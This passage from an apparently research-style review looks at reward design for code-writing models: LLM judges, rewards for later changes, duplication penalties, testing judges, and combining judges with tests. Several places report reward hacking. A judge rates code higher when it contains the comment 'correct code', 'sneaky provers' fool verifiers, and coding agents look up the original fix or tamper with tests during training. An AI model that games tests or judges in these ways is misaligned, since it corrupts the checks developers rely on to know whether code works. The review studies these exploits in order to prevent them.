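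To find out whether judges cause over-engineering, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward includes a judge, then count the files, layers and unused options in the code each copy writes. Weyssow and colleagues could have made part of this comparison, because they had models from before and after training on a judge's preferences, but they reported ratings and test results instead.

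### Rewarding success on later changes

The most direct remedy is to reward a program for how well later changes to it go. Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in EvoScore, but to compare finished models, not to train them. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also uses later changes as a test. Four coding agents solved fewer tasks when building on agents' code than on human code, a drop of up to 13.1%.

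Many traditional maintainability metrics didn't explain the drop. The clearest signs were changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, along with the amount of later code and the difficulty of the task. A reward based on the traditional metrics would therefore have missed much of the problem, but one based on later success could have caught it. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that agents did worse only when their earlier work had failed tests or left something unfinished.

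Training models on how often later changes succeed would take a lot of compute. If a model writes 16 versions of a program and an agent attempts three later changes to each, every training task needs 48 extra agent runs. The results would also be noisy. Researchers would need about 1,600 attempts on each of two versions to reliably detect a difference between 55% and 50% success. Training can average over many tasks, so it doesn't need that much certainty about any one program, but the noise would still slow it down.

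The choice of changes would matter as much as in the discount example. If most of the training changes resemble the coupon request, a model will learn to build a class for every rule, even in programs that will only ever have two rules. A good reward would need changes that the original code was not designed to handle, preferably taken from the histories of real projects.

### Penalizing duplicated logic

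A penalty for duplicated logic would target a specific fault that reviewers can easily miss. The redundancy score from *More Code, Less Reuse* could serve as the penalty, but a model could probably lower that score without reusing existing code. The score compares whole functions, so copying the logic of `normalize_email` into the middle of a long function might hide the duplicate. The score could also penalize code that is similar for good reason, such as the `rate` methods of the two discount rules.

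The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Kadam's review describes a method that discourages a model from repeating structures as it writes, but the method doesn't change the model's training or compare new code with the rest of a project. The GPT-3.5 result suggests that a model first needs a way to find existing functions. A fairer test than similarity might then be to ask for a change to the shared behaviour, such as a new rule for email addresses, and check whether every part of the program follows it.

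### Testing the judge before using it

Before training on a judge's scores, developers can make cosmetic edits like those Moon and colleagues used and check whether the scores change. This takes little effort and can reveal serious problems, such as GPT-4o's tendency to give code a higher score when it contains the comment "correct code". A model in training may well find such a flaw, as Wang and colleagues' model found most of the planted bonuses.

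The judge also has to recognise the quality it is supposed to reward. *Themis* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of programs that differ either in readability and maintainability or in security. Most existing models that output a single score performed close to chance. The largest model built for the purpose chose the preferred program over 90% of the time on most of the datasets, but only 59% of the time on one. A judge could pass every cosmetic test because it ignores style and structure, so developers need to check both that cosmetic changes don't sway it and that it recognises better code.

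Testing a judge once probably isn't enough, because a judge that has passed a fixed list of edits may still fail on a trick that the model discovers in training. Developers could repeat the test during training, starting from the model's latest programs. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers by training new provers to fool them. Some of the smaller verifiers remained exploitable through several rounds of retraining, while verifiers ten times larger withstood every attack after the first round. These results support repeated testing, but they come from school maths and don't show that a judge chosen this way leads to more maintainable code.

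### Combining judges with tests

Combining quality scores with tests is the best-supported approach, at least for protecting correctness. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, adding tests to the MyPy reward raised the small model's pass rate from 4% to 31%. With equal weights, however, a program that runs and satisfies MyPy but fails every test receives a reward of 0.5, the same as one that passes every test but lacks an annotation.

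*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends making rewards for secondary qualities depend on correctness where possible, so that a wrong program gets no reward for looking good. This is sensible, but such rewards won't always train a model well. Kirchner and colleagues found that a version of their reward that put correctness first worked less well than the one in the table above. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. They also say they may not have tuned this version properly.

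Tests need protection too. The Qwen Team found agents looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests, so it removed training tasks whose tests didn't match the request and monitored what agents did. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

None of this corrects a judge's preferences. When several programs pass all the tests, the judge's score alone decides which one the model learns from, and the selection formula still applies to those programs. If a judge prefers five classes to one function and both versions pass, it will still push the model toward writing five classes.
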